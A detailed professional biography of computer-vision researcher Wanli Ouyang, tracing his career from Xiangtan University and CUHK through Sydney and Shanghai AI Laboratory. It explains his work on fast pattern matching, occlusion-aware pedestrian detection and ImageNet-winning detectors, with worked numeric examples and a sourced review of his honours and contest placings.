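# Wanli Ouyang: A Professional Biography

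## Education, academic posts and honours

Wanli Ouyang (欧阳万里) is a researcher in computer vision, the branch of computer science that extracts information from images and video. He is a professor in the Department of Information Engineering at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK), where he also earned his doctorate. He built his early reputation on methods for finding pedestrians and other objects in photographs, and on leading teams in the yearly ImageNet image-recognition contests. He later moved to Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, and began applying machine learning to problems in the natural sciences, a field known as AI for science. That work led to FengWu, a weather-forecasting system.

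### Degrees and posts

Most of the dates here come from Ouyang himself. His curriculum vitae from about November 2017 lists a bachelor's degree in computer science from Xiangtan University in Hunan (1999 to 2003) and a master's in the same subject from Beijing University of Technology (2003 to 2006), with Chuangbai Xiao as advisor. His first publications date from his time in Beijing. They deal with the discrete cosine transform, a calculation used in JPEG images and many video formats, and with ways to run it fast on processors that execute several instructions at once. He began his doctorate in CUHK's Department of Electronic Engineering in 2007 and finished it in 2010. Its main papers are also about image transforms that require little computation.

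He then spent another six and a half years in the same department, as a research assistant from February to November 2011, a postdoctoral fellow from December 2011 to October 2013, and a research assistant professor from October 2013 to August 2017. His closest collaborator in this period was Xiaogang Wang, who belonged to the department and to MMLab, CUHK's Multimedia Laboratory. Wang had been a master's student in MMLab from 2001 to 2003, left for a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and returned to CUHK as an assistant professor in 2009. MMLab's *People / Alumni* page lists Kaiming He, who went on to Microsoft and Facebook, and many people who joined SenseTime, a Chinese computer-vision company.

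Ouyang supervised students there jointly with Wang. MMLab credits them with three doctoral graduates, Tong Xiao and Xiao Chu in 2017 and Wei Yang in 2018. Ouyang's own list has five co-supervised students, including Chu and Yang but not Tong Xiao. Hong Kong's Research Grants Council also gave him two grants, HK$500,000 for work on human pose and social interaction from 2015 to 2017, and HK$695,861 for work on object detection from October 2015 to September 2018. The second grant had a year left when he left for Australia. By then he counted 38 papers at five leading conferences in vision and machine learning, and 3,206 citations on Google Scholar.

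In August 2017 Ouyang became a senior lecturer in the School of Electrical and Information Engineering at the University of Sydney, where he later rose to associate professor. He then moved to Shanghai AI Laboratory as a professor, probably in 2021 or 2022. His home page announces the move without a date, but it lists a fellowship he won as a Sydney researcher in 2021, and the newest conference papers on it are from 2022.

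The professorship at CUHK has no public start date either. CUHK's staff page lists him only as Professor and Global STEM Scholar. He held the Hong Kong and Shanghai posts at the same time by 20 November 2024, since both appear in the speaker's biography for his astronomy colloquium talk, *AI for Science, Opportunities and Challenges*. This is the only clear overlap in his career. His earlier posts were consecutive, and his move from CUHK to Sydney took place within a single month.

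Ouyang appears to have held his CUHK post in late 2026. *Video-DeepResearch* (Fang, Zeng et al., 2026), an August 2026 paper on AI agents that carry out research using video and other media, lists CUHK as his only affiliation. That doesn't prove he has left Shanghai, because authors with two employers often name just one.

### Honours

Ouyang's list of prizes begins with a national scholarship in 2000 and includes awards for his master's thesis in 2006 and his work as a tutor at CUHK in 2009. The table lists his later prizes, except contest results.

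| Honour | Awarding body | Year | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral Consortium grant, Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR) | IEEE | 2010 | Ouyang, 2017 CV |
| Outstanding reviewer | International Conference on Computer Vision | 2015 | Ouyang, 2017 CV |
| Outstanding Young Author Award | IEEE Circuits and Systems Society | 2020 | Ouyang, home page; CUHK, without the year |
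| Future Fellowship | Australian Research Council | 2021 | Ouyang, home page; CUHK, without the year |
| Vice-Chancellor's Award for Outstanding Research | University of Sydney | No year | Ouyang, home page; CUHK |
| "Rising star" listing | *The Australian* (newspaper) | No year | Ouyang, home page |
| Global STEM Scholar | Presumably the Hong Kong government's Global STEM Professorship Scheme | No year | CUHK |

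The Future Fellowship is probably the most important of these because it is a competitive national award for mid-career researchers. Ouyang notes that only nine people at Sydney received one in 2021. The Young Author Award went to a 2017 paper on detecting objects in video, for which he was the corresponding author. His 2024 talk biography instead lists a best-paper award from the journal that published the paper, and it is unclear whether this is a second prize or a looser name for the first. Agreement between CUHK and Ouyang adds only a little evidence, since academics usually supply the text of their own staff pages.

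CUHK lists Ouyang as a former associate editor of *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*, the *International Journal of Computer Vision* and *Pattern Recognition*. An associate editor picks the reviewers for a paper and recommends whether to accept it. He has also been a senior area chair at CVPR, one of the people who oversee reviewing for a subfield. In the 2024 biography, he adds that he held the same role at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The sources give no dates for these roles.

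Ouyang's reported Fellowship of the IEEE, the international engineering society, lacks support. Few members become Fellows. For 2026 the board received 1,268 nominations and elevated 350 people, according to IEEE Computer Society (2025). Nominees must already be Senior Members, and Ouyang was one by 2017, so he could have been nominated. But he isn't in IEEE's alphabetical list for 2025, which goes straight from Timothy Oshea to Ram Bilas Pachori. He also isn't among the 2026 Fellows whom the Computer Society put forward, or in IEEE's *2026 NEWLY ELEVATED FELLOWS* for mainland China.

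Neither of the two 2026 lists would include someone whom IEEE elected from a Hong Kong address through one of its other societies. Ouyang was probably not elected in the classes of 2023 or 2024, because speakers rarely leave a Fellowship out of a biography, and his from November 2024 mentions a paper prize and three journals but no Fellowship. CUHK doesn't mention one either. An election in 2026 or 2027 remains possible, but this report lists him as a Senior Member until IEEE or his university confirms a Fellowship.

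### Who supervised the doctorate

Ouyang names Wai-Kuen Cham, of the Department of Electronic Engineering, as his doctoral advisor. Wang did not supervise his doctorate, although Ouyang's best-known early papers are with Wang and he describes himself on his home page as "with MMlab".

The dates are stronger evidence than the department, since Wang belonged to it too. Ouyang began his doctorate in 2007, when Wang was still a student in Massachusetts, and was two years into it by the time Wang joined the faculty. The publications are consistent with this. Ouyang's papers with Cham start in 2009 and include two in 2010, the year he finished. His first with Wang, on detecting partly hidden pedestrians, appeared in June 2012, when he was already a postdoctoral fellow. He is also missing from MMLab's list of former students, but this is weak evidence because the list doesn't include him as a member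 of staff either, despite his years of work with Wang.

### Fast pattern matching

Ouyang's first-author papers with Cham deal with pattern matching in its strictest sense, which means finding every place in a larger picture where a small picture, the template, occurs, allowing for some noise. The obvious method is to lay the template over every possible position and compare pixel by pixel. If t is the list of the template's pixel values and w is the list for the window beneath it, the usual measure of mismatch is the sum of the squared differences, ‖t − w‖². A window counts as a match if this sum is no greater than a chosen threshold.

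Comparing a template with every window of an image takes a lot of computation. A template of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 pixels and fits in 938,961 positions in an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. One search therefore requires about 960 million squared differences, nearly all of them for windows that look nothing like the template.

A little linear algebra gets rid of most of this work. Take a few vectors that are orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and all are at right angles to one another, and make them the rows of a matrix V. Multiplying t − w by V gives one number per row, the extent of the difference in that direction. Now imagine adding further vectors until they form a complete set of axes for the space. By Pythagoras, ‖t − w‖² equals the sum of the squares along all the axes. V keeps only some of those squares, and squares are never negative, so

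‖V(t − w)‖² ≤ ‖t − w‖².

If the left side exceeds the threshold, the right side must exceed it too, so the search can drop the window without a full comparison. Specialists call such a method "full-search equivalent" because it returns exactly what an exhaustive search would.

A template of four pixels is enough to see it work. Let t = (10, 12, 30, 28), set the threshold at 20, and use two vectors: v₁ = ½(1, 1, 1, 1), which measures overall brightness, and v₂ = ½(1, 1, −1, −1), which measures how far the first half outshines the second. The template's own projections are 40 and −18, and the search needs to compute them only once. Here are four windows:

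| Window w | Squared difference along v₁ | Total after v₂ | Full distance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (40, 42, 38, 40) | 1,600 | Not needed | 2,008 | Out after one projection |
| (28, 30, 12, 10) | 0 | 1,296 | 1,296 | Out after two |
| (5, 17, 35, 23) | 0 | 0 | 100 | Survives both, fails the full comparison |
| (11, 12, 29, 28) | 0 | 1 | 2 | Match |

The first window is too bright. Its projection on v₁ is 80 and the template's is 40, so the squared gap is 1,600, far above 20. The second has the right overall brightness but is bright where the template is dark, which shows in its projection on v₂. The third differs from the template only in directions that v₁ and v₂ do not measure, so the bound stays at zero and the search has to compute the full sum. Such windows take extra time but can't cause an error.

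This method saves time only if a computer can project the windows quickly. If each projection took a multiplication for every pixel, a few projections would use up the time saved. The speed depends on the choice of vectors, which is the part of the problem Ouyang worked on. In *Fast algorithm for Walsh Hadamard transform on sliding windows* (2010), he and Cham used vectors whose entries, apart from a common scale factor, are all +1 or −1, like the two in the example. Projecting onto them takes only additions and subtractions. Neighbouring windows also share most of their pixels, so much of the arithmetic can be reused from one window to the next. For v₁, when the window slides one column to the right, the computer subtracts the column that drops out and adds the one that comes in.

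*Fast pattern matching using orthogonal Haar transform*, which Ouyang presented with Renqi Zhang and Cham at CVPR the same year, used a different family of vectors. Haar vectors are zero outside a block of the window, so a projection needs only a few sums over rectangles. In January 2012, Ouyang, Cham, Federico Tombari, Stefano Mattoccia and Luigi Di Stefano published a comparison of competing algorithms that find the same matches as a full search. Ouyang published further papers on the subject with Cham in 2013 and 2016, after he had begun working with Wang.

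### Object detection and convolutional networks

Pattern matching finds copies of one particular picture. It doesn't work for finding people, because two photographs of pedestrians in different coats and poses may differ in almost every pixel. Object detection is the harder task of finding every object of given kinds in an image, such as every person and every car, and drawing a box around each. A detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. To grade it, researchers compare these boxes with hand-drawn ones and usually accept a box if it overlaps the hand-drawn one by more than a set proportion. A box around some other object, such as a lamp post, counts as a mistake.

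Most of the detectors in Ouyang's later work are convolutional networks, neural networks that apply the same small learned filters at every position of an image. A filter is a grid of numbers, often three by three. The network lays it over a patch, multiplies each number by the pixel beneath, adds up the products, and moves to the next position. This resembles template matching, since among patches of equal overall strength, the one with the largest sum is also nearest to the filter in squared distance. But nobody supplies the template. Training starts with arbitrary numbers in the filters and gradually adjusts them to reduce errors on labelled examples. Later layers apply filters to the results of earlier ones, so the first may respond to edges, later ones to a wheel or a head, and the last to a whole car or person.

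## Detecting partly hidden pedestrians

Pedestrian detection became Ouyang's main subject when he moved from Cham's field to work with Wang. Around 2012 it was still a hard problem because people vary in dress and pose and are often partly hidden by cars, prams or one another. Researchers call this partial hiding occlusion.

Most detectors of the time were pipelines of separately built stages. The first stage usually computed histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), a hand-designed summary of the edge directions in each small patch of the image. A deformable part model then searched for body parts such as the head, torso and legs, allowing each to shift a little from its usual place. Some systems added a method for guessing which parts were hidden, and a classifier made the final decision. Researchers tuned HOG to suit one simple classifier, kept it fixed while they built part models, and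 then kept both fixed while they worked on occlusion. Later stages could not recover any useful detail that HOG had discarded.

### The 2012 visibility model

Ouyang and Wang, in *A Discriminative Deep Model for Pedestrian Detection with Occlusion Handling* (2012), changed only the occlusion piece. Many part models simply added up the scores of their part detectors. When a car hides someone's legs, the leg detector returns a very low score and drags the total down with it. Ouyang and Wang therefore multiplied each part's score, sᵢ, by an estimate hᵢ of how likely that part is to be visible, from 0 to 1:

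total = h₁s₁ + h₂s₂ + … , and probability of a pedestrian = 1 / (1 + e^(−total)).

Setting every h to 1 gives the old method. The table applies both methods to a person whose legs are behind a car, using invented numbers and only three parts.

| Part | Score | Estimated visibility | Score × visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head and shoulders | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.80 |
| Torso | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.35 |
| Legs | −4.0 | 0.1 | −0.40 |
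| Total | −0.5 | | 2.75 |
| Probability of a pedestrian | 38% | | 94% |

A detector that reports anything above 50% misses this person with the plain sum and finds them with the weighted one.

Estimating the visibilities is the hard part, because a low score doesn't always mean that a body part is hidden. If a detector treated every low-scoring part as hidden, it could mistake a round road sign for the head of a pedestrian whose body is hidden. Ouyang and Wang tested an extreme version of this approach, keeping only the best-scoring of their 20 parts. The miss rate, the share of real pedestrians that a detector fails to find, was 82% for fully visible people and 96% for partly hidden ones.

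Detectors for single parts also make mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, a woman's left shoulder is visible but scores low, while the left-leg detector wrongly matches a pram. Larger parts that overlap these give better evidence, since head-and-shoulders scores high and both-legs scores low. The model therefore uses six small, seven medium and seven large parts, and it learns from examples how the visibility of each part relates to that of the parts it overlaps. The large parts also represent patterns of occlusion, such as a person with only head and shoulders showing. Training did not require labels for the hidden parts.

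Existing test sets contained few hidden people, so Ouyang and Wang put together 1,063 images that each had at least one. On the partly hidden pedestrians, their model had a miss rate of 59%, against 64% for a weighted sum of the same part scores and 65% for two leading part models. On fully visible pedestrians, the figures were 24%, 25% and 26%. The model therefore helped mostly with hidden pedestrians, as a model of occlusion should. But it still missed 93% of heavily hidden people in images from the Caltech pedestrian dataset, against 96% for the part model it was built to improve on.

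### The joint model of 2013

The 2012 model still used fixed HOG features and part detectors. In *Joint Deep Learning for Pedestrian Detection*, Ouyang and Wang (2013) combined feature extraction, part detection, occlusion handling and classification in one convolutional network and trained them together.

The network evaluates one candidate window at a time, resized to 84 by 28 pixels. Its input is three maps of that size. One holds the brightness of each pixel, another holds half-size copies of the brightness and colour channels, and the last holds half-size maps of edges. The first layer applies 64 filters, each nine pixels square, and produces 64 maps of 76 by 20 values. Average pooling then replaces each four-by-four block with its mean, which reduces the maps to 19 by 5 and makes the network less sensitive to small shifts in the image.

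A second layer has 20 filters, one for each body part in the 2012 scheme. Filters in a convolutional layer are normally all the same size, but these differ in size because body parts do. Each filter produces a map showing how well its part matches at every position.

Next comes the deformation layer, which lets a part shift from its usual place at a learned cost. For one part, it computes

B = M − (c₁D₁ + c₂D₂ + c₃D₃ + c₄D₄), then s = the largest value in B.

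M is the part's score map. D₁ to D₄ are fixed maps that record each position's squared horizontal distance, squared vertical distance, horizontal distance and vertical distance from the part's usual place. The learned weights c₁ to c₄ set the penalty for each kind of displacement. B is the score map after the penalty, and s is the single score the layer outputs for the part. Suppose a leg filter scores 3 at the usual place, 5 two steps to the right and 6 four steps to the right, and the only penalty is 0.25 times the squared horizontal distance. The penalized scores are 3, 4 and 2, so the layer picks the position two steps to the right and returns 4. Larger weights leave the part little room to move, while setting them all to zero removes the penalty.

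The 20 part scores then go to the visibility layers. A small part with score s has visibility σ(c + gs), where c and g are learned numbers (this c is separate from the displacement weights) and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), which always lies between 0 and 1. For a medium or large part, the network also adds the visibilities from the level below, each multiplied by a learned weight, before applying σ. In the example of the person behind the car, the left-leg filter might match a wheel and score 2, while the right-leg and both-legs filters score −3. With c = 0 and every weight equal to 1, the left leg gets a visibility of 0.88 and the right leg 0.05. Both-legs gets σ(0.88 + 0.05 − 3), or about 0.11, because its own low score outweighs the false match on the left leg. The last layer combines the top-level visibilities into an estimated probability that the window contains a pedestrian.

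Ouyang and Wang trained all of this with back-propagation, the standard method for neural networks, which works backwards from the error in the final estimate to find how each number in the network contributed to it. The correction passes from the final decision to the visibility weights, the part scores, the displacement penalties, the part filters and finally the first 64 filters. In the deformation layer, it passes only through the highest-scoring position. So when the network rejects a real pedestrian with hidden legs, the same error can adjust both how it treats missing legs and what it counts as a leg. Ouyang and Wang built the network up in stages, adding a layer and retraining everything each time.

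Some of the system was designed by hand rather than learned from data. An older detector with hand-designed features ran first and threw out most windows, so the network could not detect anyone this filter had rejected. The 20 parts were also chosen by hand.

### Results on the Caltech dataset

The main test used the Caltech dataset. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of road-scene datasets, describes it as a pioneering large collection of urban driving video. Ouyang and Wang trained on about 4,000 pedestrian examples and 60,000 non-pedestrian examples from the dataset's training portion, and tested on separate video.

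A detector can miss fewer people by accepting weaker evidence, but it then raises more false alarms. The standard measure therefore takes the miss rate at nine settings, from one false alarm per hundred images to one per image, and computes their geometric mean (the ninth root of their product), so a lower score is better. The headline figure covers only a "reasonable" subset of people who are at least 50 pixels tall and less than 35% hidden. Someone hidden from the waist down, like the person in the worked example, would normally not count. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) object in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* that such a subset can leave out even a person standing directly in front of the car.

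The joint model's miss rate was 39%, compared with 68% for HOG with a simple classifier and 63% for the best-known deformable part model. The "9% reduction" in the 2013 abstract means nine percentage points, from 48% to 39%. Ouyang, Zeng and Wang (2013) had presented the model with the 48% miss rate a few months earlier, in *Modeling Mutual Visibility Relationship in Pedestrian Detection*. That model handles pedestrians who hide one another by estimating their visibility together, which the joint model cannot do because it evaluates each window separately.

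In the 2018 journal version, *Jointly learning deep features, deformable parts, occlusion and classification for pedestrian detection*, Ouyang, Zhou and colleagues report the effects of removing or freezing parts of the 2013 network.

| Version | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Full joint model | 39% |
| No visibility reasoning | 41% |
| Ordinary two-layer convolutional network, with no deformation layer or visibility reasoning | 43% |
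| First-layer filters trained separately, then frozen | 44% |
| Brightness as the only input | 47% |
| HOG and colour features instead of learned ones | 47% |
| HOG features alone | 50% |
| The 2012 model | 53% |

The ordinary two-layer network beat the earlier 48%, so more than half of the nine-point gain did not depend on modeling parts or occlusion. The deformation layer and visibility reasoning together added the other four points. Visibility reasoning alone added two, which is not surprising because the subset excludes the worst cases of occlusion. Freezing the first-layer filters made the result five points worse, which is the best evidence for the paper's main claim that its components work better when trained together.

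The joint model did not lead on every dataset. On the ETH dataset, also of street scenes, its miss rate was 45%, compared with 41% for the model for pedestrians who hide one another. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the joint model did worse because the training set used there was smaller, with about 2,000 pedestrian examples.

### The 2018 version

By 2018 much larger networks were available. The journal version replaced the two convolutional layers with VGG16, a 16-layer network already trained on ImageNet photographs, and replaced the hand-designed filter with a network that proposes candidate boxes. It kept the deformation layer and visibility reasoning, now with 27 parts in three sizes plus a whole-body detector.

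The miss rate on Caltech fell to 11.71%, or 8.57% with corrected labels. Other researchers had redrawn the original annotations to fix errors, which alone lowered the miss rate of the unchanged 2013 design from 39% to about 33%. With the corrected labels, VGG16 alone had a miss rate of 13.36%. Adding parts lowered it to 12.86%, the deformation layer to 11.91% and visibility reasoning to 11.09%. The remaining 2.5 points came from two general techniques: keeping the feature maps at a higher resolution, and training more on background that the detector had mistaken for people. The ideas from 2013 still helped, but most of the improvement since then came from the bigger network. The detector still raised false alarms on cars and missed some heavily hidden or very small pedestrians.

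Ouyang calls this line of research "the first work modeling deformation in deep CNN" (deep convolutional network). He also lists the 2013 paper as a "most influential paper", a label from Paper Digest, a website that ranks conference papers. Its *Most Influential ICCV 2013 Paper* (2026) places the paper 14th among those from the conference.

### How later detectors handle occlusion

The 2013 deformation layer returned one best position per part, which suits a person with one head but not an object with repeated features. Wang notes this limit in *DeepID-Net*, a set of slides on the successor for general objects, and adds that the 2013 layer was built for a single class of object.

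Criticism also came from a paper Wang co-wrote. In *Pedestrian Detection aided by Deep Learning Semantic Tasks*, Tian, Luo and colleagues (2015) argued that a network trained only to answer "pedestrian or not" confuses people with background that resembles them. They trained their network to recognise other things too, such as bags, trees and vehicles. Wang's slides give its miss rate on Caltech as 17%, but the 2018 journal paper gives 21%.

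Today's detectors generally don't use a predefined list of body parts. Many belong to the YOLO family, which predicts all the boxes in an image in a single pass and learns useful features during training. *DensePed-Lite* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a small YOLO model and handles occlusion partly by lowering a box's confidence score when the positions of the box's edges are uncertain. Together with two other changes, this raised the share of people found in CrowdHuman, a dataset of dense crowds, from 67.8% to 71.3%.

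Occlusion is still a problem. In *Occlusion for Free* (2026), a detector misses 3% of visible pedestrians in the KITTI driving dataset and 27% of largely hidden ones. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues ran eight detectors, including three versions of YOLOv12, on about 195,000 pedestrians from 31 European cities. At one common confidence setting, the miss rate was on average 21 percentage points higher when a hip, knee or ankle was hidden than when it was visible. The difference was 12 points for arm and shoulder joints and about 5 for the eyes, ears and nose. Their typical case is a pedestrian standing behind a vehicle with only the upper body in view.

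## ImageNet contests and the automated design of detectors

The deformation layer of 2013 handled one class of object, the pedestrian. Ouyang's next detectors had to find 200 classes, from rabbits to traffic lights, for the detection task in the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, a yearly contest. ImageNet (2016) also included a video task with 30 classes, introduced the year before. Each task had one ranking for teams that trained only on the contest's own data and another for teams that added outside data. "First in the ImageNet challenge" can therefore mean first in any of these rankings, and Ouyang's biographies use the phrase loosely.

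### Mean average precision

The contest ranked entries by mean average precision (mAP) and by the number of classes in which each had the best score. It measured the overlap between a detected box and a hand-drawn one by intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Two boxes of 10 by 10 pixels, one shifted two pixels sideways from the other, share 80 pixels and together cover 120, so their intersection over union is 0.67.

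To find the average precision for one class, take all the detector's boxes for that class and go down the list from most to least confident. Precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. Average precision is the average of the precision over all levels of recall. Suppose the test images contain four dogs and the detector outputs five boxes:

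| Rank | Correct? | Dogs found | Precision so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1 of 4 | 100% |
| 2 | No | 1 of 4 | 50% |
| 3 | Yes | 2 of 4 | 67% |
| 4 | No | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| 5 | Yes | 3 of 4 | 60% |

Each dog contributes the precision at the point where the detector found it, and the missed dog contributes zero. The average precision is (100 + 67 + 60 + 0) / 4, or about 57%. If the same detector scores 83% on cats, its mAP over the two classes is 70%. A wrong sixth box would leave the average precision for dogs at 57%, so false alarms lower the score little if the detector gives them low confidence.

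### DeepID-Net

R-CNN was the leading object detector in 2014. It picks out boxes that may contain an object, crops and resizes each one, runs a convolutional network on the crop and classifies the result. DeepID-Net, which Ouyang, Wang and colleagues presented at CVPR in 2015, kept this overall procedure but changed most of its components.

Its new layer, def-pooling, applies the 2013 idea to many small blocks of the image instead of once to the whole window. For one part filter with score map m, the output at position (x, y) is

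b(x, y) = the largest value of m(x + i, y + j) − cost(i, j), for i and j from −R to R.

The penalty for moving a part by i and j is learned, as before. Suppose a wheel filter produces a single row of scores, 0, 5, 1, 0, 0, 1, 2, 6, with blocks centred on the second and seventh positions, R = 1 and a penalty of 1 per step. The first block returns the 5 at its centre. The second returns 6 − 1 = 5, because the 6 is one step from its centre, so both wheels of a car are detected.

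The 2013 layer is the special case of def-pooling in which one block covers the entire map. Ordinary max-pooling, which keeps the highest score in each block, is the case with no penalty for movement inside the block. Def-pooling can follow any convolutional layer, and the classes share its filters. The same filter for circles helps detect cars, traffic lights and iPods, and training sets later weights so that circles near the bottom of a box count as evidence for a car.

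The other main change was in pre-training, the first round of training on a large related dataset. R-CNN's network was first trained to classify whole photographs into 1,000 classes. Such a network should give the same answer regardless of an object's position or apparent size, but a detector's output has to change when a box is in the wrong place. Ouyang and colleagues therefore pre-trained on objects cropped from the photographs using hand-drawn boxes. With the same base network as R-CNN, this raised mAP from 29.9% to 34.3%.

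They also measured the whole system on validation images, adding one component at a time.

| Component added | mAP |
|---|---|
| R-CNN alone | 29.9% |
| Discarding unlikely boxes early | 30.9% |
| Better base network, in three steps | 37.8% |
| Pre-training on cropped objects | 40.4% |
| Second source of candidate boxes | 42.7% |
| Def-pooling | 44.9% |
| Pre-training at several scales | 47.3% |
| Classification of the whole scene | 47.8% |
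| Correction of box edges | 48.2% |
| Averaging several models | 50.7% |

Def-pooling accounts for 2.2 of the 20.8 points, and switching to base networks designed by other groups accounts for 6.9. DeepID-Net scored 50.3% on the contest's test images by averaging four models, which the paper compares with 31% for a single R-CNN model. The single-model scores were 47.9% for DeepID-Net and 31.4% for R-CNN, which is still a very large difference.

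Ouyang, Wang and colleagues reported in September 2014 that DeepID-Net ranked second in that year's contest, and they gave its mAP as 45%. The winner, Google's GoogLeNet, scored 43.9% on the test images, so both the 45% and the 50.3% probably come from work done after the deadline.

### T-CNN

A detector for photographs can process a video one frame at a time, but its confidence score for the same animal may change sharply as the animal blurs or turns. *T-CNN* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2016) added steps that use the rest of the video to correct the detections in each frame.

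They started with two still-image detectors. One was DeepID-Net. The other was CRAFT, from Yang, Yan and colleagues (2016), in *Craft Objects from Images*, which uses a second network to filter the candidate boxes. T-CNN then processes their output as follows:

1. It ranks all the detections in a video by score. Most videos contain only a few classes, so it lowers the scores of classes that don't appear near the top. A lone "turtle" in a video full of red pandas loses confidence.
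2. It copies each box to neighbouring frames, using an estimate of how the pixels move to shift the box. This fills in frames where the detector missed the object. Where copies overlap, only the highest-scoring box survives.
3. It runs a tracker from the most confident detections, which gives a chain of boxes following one object through time, or "tubelet". If the scores along a tubelet are mostly high, T-CNN moves all of them into a higher range, including those from bad frames. Otherwise it moves them into a lower range.
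4. It rescales the scores from each branch to run from 0 to 1 and merges the results.

The clearest measurement of the first two steps comes from the 2016 contest, where the Hong Kong team entered the same four-model system with and without them. The system scored 76.8% with them and 74.1% without them in ImageNet's official results. This 2.7-point gain is useful but small compared with the team's 16-point lead over the next team in 2015. Most of that lead probably came from the still-image detectors, although the tubelet step may also have contributed.

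*Recent Advances in Object Detection*, a 2018 survey, credits T-CNN with introducing tubelets and describes tubelet methods as the most widely used approach to video. It also notes that running a detector on every frame is slow. Later systems ran the full network only on occasional key frames and reused its features for the frames in between.

### GBD-Net

*Crafting GBD-Net for Object Detection* (Zeng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2016) combined close and wide views of each box, using each view to correct the other. Some boxes are hard to classify from their contents alone. A patch of brown fur could belong to several animals, and a wider view would show which. But at a fixed input size, a wider view loses detail, such as the ear shape that distinguishes a rabbit from a hamster.

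For every candidate box, GBD-Net (gated bi-directional network) takes four regions with the same centre, 0.8, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.7 times the box's width and height. It resizes their features to the same dimensions, so the smallest region has the most detail and the largest has the most context. Call these features x₁ to x₄. Information then passes through the regions in both directions. Leaving out constant terms, the version used in the contest computes

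uᵢ = r(A∗xᵢ) + gᵢ · r(B∗uᵢ₋₁), from smaller regions to larger,

dᵢ = r(C∗xᵢ) + kᵢ · r(D∗dᵢ₊₁), from larger regions to smaller,

yᵢ = xᵢ + β · max(uᵢ, dᵢ).

A to D are learned filters that differ from region to region, ∗ applies a filter at every position, and r replaces negative numbers with zero. The gates g and k are numbers between 0 and 1, computed by applying further filters to the features of the sending region: gᵢ = σ(E∗xᵢ₋₁) and kᵢ = σ(F∗xᵢ₊₁), with the same σ as in the pedestrian model. The output yᵢ is the original features plus a correction, which the constant β keeps small.

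The paper's example is a rabbit's head. Suppose the region around the head gives evidence of 1 for a rabbit, and the smaller region showing the ears passes it a message of 3. With the gate at 0.9, the total u is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. But if the ears belong to a costume and a girl's face is beneath them, the message should not count. The gate's filters also cover neighbouring positions, so they can respond to the face and lower the gate. With the gate at 0.1, u is only 1.3.

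Zeng and colleagues tested the parts of an earlier version on validation images:

| Version | mAP |
|---|---|
| One region, whichever size | 45.2% to 46.3% |
| Several regions, no messages between them (an earlier method) | 47.3% |
| Four regions with messages, no gates, trained from scratch | 42.3% |
| The same, starting from the weights of a trained GBD-Net | 48.2% |
| Four regions with messages and gates | 48.9% |

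Without gates, the messages made the network worse than the single-region baseline unless it started from good weights. When it did start from good weights, gates added only 0.7 points. They may therefore have helped mainly by making the network trainable, and less by blocking misleading messages like the costume ears.

The contest version brought larger gains, and their size depended a good deal on β. In one comparison, mAP was 49.4% with no messages, 52.0% with β = 1 and 53.6% with β = 0.1. The benefit shrank as the base network improved, from 3.7 points for the small network used in most of the tests to 2.2 points (56.6% to 58.8%) for the 269-layer network behind the contest entry. Better candidate boxes then raised the larger network's score to 60.7%. Scene context, testing each image at several sizes and some smaller adjustments raised it to 65%. Averaging six models, two of which did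 not use GBD-Net, raised it to 68%.

### The contest record

The official results for 2015 and 2016 list two teams from CUHK and SenseTime, CUImage for photographs and CUVideo for video. Ouyang was on both teams each year. The placings below are based on mAP.

| Year and task | Training data | Team | Place | mAP | Winner, if another team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, photographs | Provided | CUImage | 3rd | 52.7% | MSRA, 62.1% |
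| 2015, photographs | Extra | CUImage | 2nd | 54.2% | Amax, 57.8% |
| 2015, video | Provided | CUVideo | 1st | 67.8% | |
| 2015, video | Extra | CUVideo | 2nd | 69.7% | Amax, 73.1% |
| 2016, photographs | Provided | CUImage | 1st | 66.3% | |
| 2016, photographs | Extra | CUImage | 1st | 66.0% | |
| 2016, video | Provided | CUVideo | 2nd | 76.8% | NUIST, 80.8% |
| 2016, video with tracking | Provided | CUVideo | 1st | 55.9% | |

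In his biography for a 2024 talk, Ouyang says he "led the team ranking first in the 2015 and 2016" challenge. For 2015, this is true only of video detection without outside data, where CUVideo had the best score in 28 of the 30 classes. MSRA, Microsoft's research group in Asia, won the main photograph task that year and was best in 194 of 200 classes. The 2016 claim is much stronger, because CUImage won the photograph task in both rankings.

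Even so, CUImage won the main 2016 contest by only one percentage point over Hikvision, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras. Hikvision's best single model scored 63.40% and CUImage's single GBD-Net 63.36%, so model averaging decided the order. CUImage's lead was wider by class, as it scored highest in 109 of the 200. In the ranking with extra data, the team used 862 landmarks it had marked on the objects by hand, but scored slightly lower than without them.

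"Led" seems a fair word for Ouyang's part, though the results pages don't name team leaders. He is listed first on both teams in ImageNet's 2015 results, and first of 22 on CUImage in 2016. He also presented the winning entry at the 2016 ImageNet workshop, in a talk listed as *CRAFTing GBD-Net*. On CUVideo that year he is listed third, after Hongsheng Li and Kai Kang. But according to the papers' author notes, Xingyu Zeng and Ouyang contributed equally to GBD-Net, while Kang and Li share first authorship of T-CNN and Ouyang is its corresponding author.

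CUHK's biography omits ImageNet 2015 but lists ImageNet 2016 and first place in the 2018 detection challenge on COCO, Microsoft's dataset of everyday scenes. It doesn't specify the team or the ranking, and Ouyang's 2024 biography doesn't mention the COCO win, so that win has less support than the ImageNet ones.

### From designing by hand to searching

Contest detectors took a lot of manual work, because people chose the layers, the size of each region and settings such as β, then tried the alternatives one by one. In his Sydney years, Ouyang turned to methods that search for such choices automatically. His home page lists a talk titled "From Manual Design to Automatic Deep Learning" and papers from 2020 to 2022 on searching for network architectures, for ways of altering training images, and for the order in which a network sees its examples. One of them, *AutoPedestrian* (2021), applies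 automated search to pedestrian detection, which he had worked on earlier.

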